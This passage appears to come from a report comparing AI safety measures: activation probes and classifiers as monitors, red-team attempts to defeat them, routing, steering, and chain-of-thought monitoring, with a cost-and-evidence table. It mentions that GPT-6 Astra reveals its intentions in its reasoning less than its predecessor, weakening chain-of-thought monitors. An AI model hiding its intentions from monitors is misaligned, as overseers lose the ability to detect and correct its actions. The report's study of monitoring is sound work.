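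Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment that scored conversations without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At that rate, 50 of every 100,000 exchanges would end in a refusal, but the flag rate alone does not show how many of those 50 would be harmful.

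The paper compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first version of the system. The 0.38%, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), was the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The team's own version of the older design had a rate of 0.073% on production traffic, so the real reduction is probably closer to a third.

The savings in computation are much larger, as the new system uses only 3.5% as much as the older design. The 2025 paper reported that the older design added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, which suggests that the new one adds less than 1%. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat the new system, testers found one serious weakness, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

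### Blocking an answer or changing it

In both systems, software outside the model uses a signal from the model's activations to decide whether to stop or refuse. The model does not use that signal to revise its answer. This works well for questions about weapons, where withholding an answer is usually right. A monitor could also block the answer that recommended 500 milligrams of paracetamol, but the parent would still need the correct dose.

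A false alarm from a monitor is also easier to contain. It blocks or delays one answer, and the developer can adjust the threshold without retraining the model. Steering on the same false alarm would alter the text in ways the user and developer might not notice.

OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra's tool use for signs of misaligned behavior, using a system modelled on one that reads the chain of thought. It reports that this takes significant compute, whereas a probe takes almost none. Chain-of-thought monitoring also depends on the model revealing its intentions in its reasoning, which Astra does less than its predecessor.

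### Steering in public assistants

For a day in May 2024, Anthropic let the public use a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, as a research demonstration rather than a safety measure. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer steers its regular assistant, since a company could do so without announcing it. In the systems Kramár and Cunningham describe, probes detect harmful requests but don't alter the model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues propose, as future work, feeding the classifier's signals into the model's sampling. Anthropic has proposed activation capping as a remedy for persona drift, but the evidence for it comes from open models.

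Compute is unlikely to be the obstacle, at least for a fixed vector. Steering introduced errors on medical questions, and unrelated steering weakened refusals. These are more plausible reasons for caution, but neither paper gives them as its reasons.

### Access, cost and evidence

| Method | Access needed | Running cost | Evidence from real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on written rules | Weights | Longer reasoning, in models that reason | 65% to 80% fewer undesired responses in sensitive ChatGPT conversations |
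| Routing | Control of the service | Another model for flagged messages, sometimes a costlier one | None separate from retraining |
| Safety summaries | Earlier conversations and the prompt | A second model to write notes | Internal tests only |
| Probes as monitors | Activations | Very low, plus a classifier for escalated traffic | 0.05% of a month's Claude traffic flagged |
| Separate self-critique | The prompt | Two more calls per round | None in the documents above |
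| Steering for safety | Activations | Very low for a fixed vector | None in the documents above |

A business that builds on someone else's model through an API usually can't read or change the model's activations, so it depends on the model's developer for probes and steering. It can still add instructions, ask for a critique or choose a different model for some requests.

The figures from real use don't show which method works better, because the ChatGPT results measure the quality of answers and the Claude result measures how often a monitor would intervene. OpenAI could have separated the effect of routing from that of retraining by sending a random half of flagged messages to the reasoning model, leaving the rest with the default model, and having clinicians rate the answers. Its 2025 posts on sensitive conversations don't report such a comparison.
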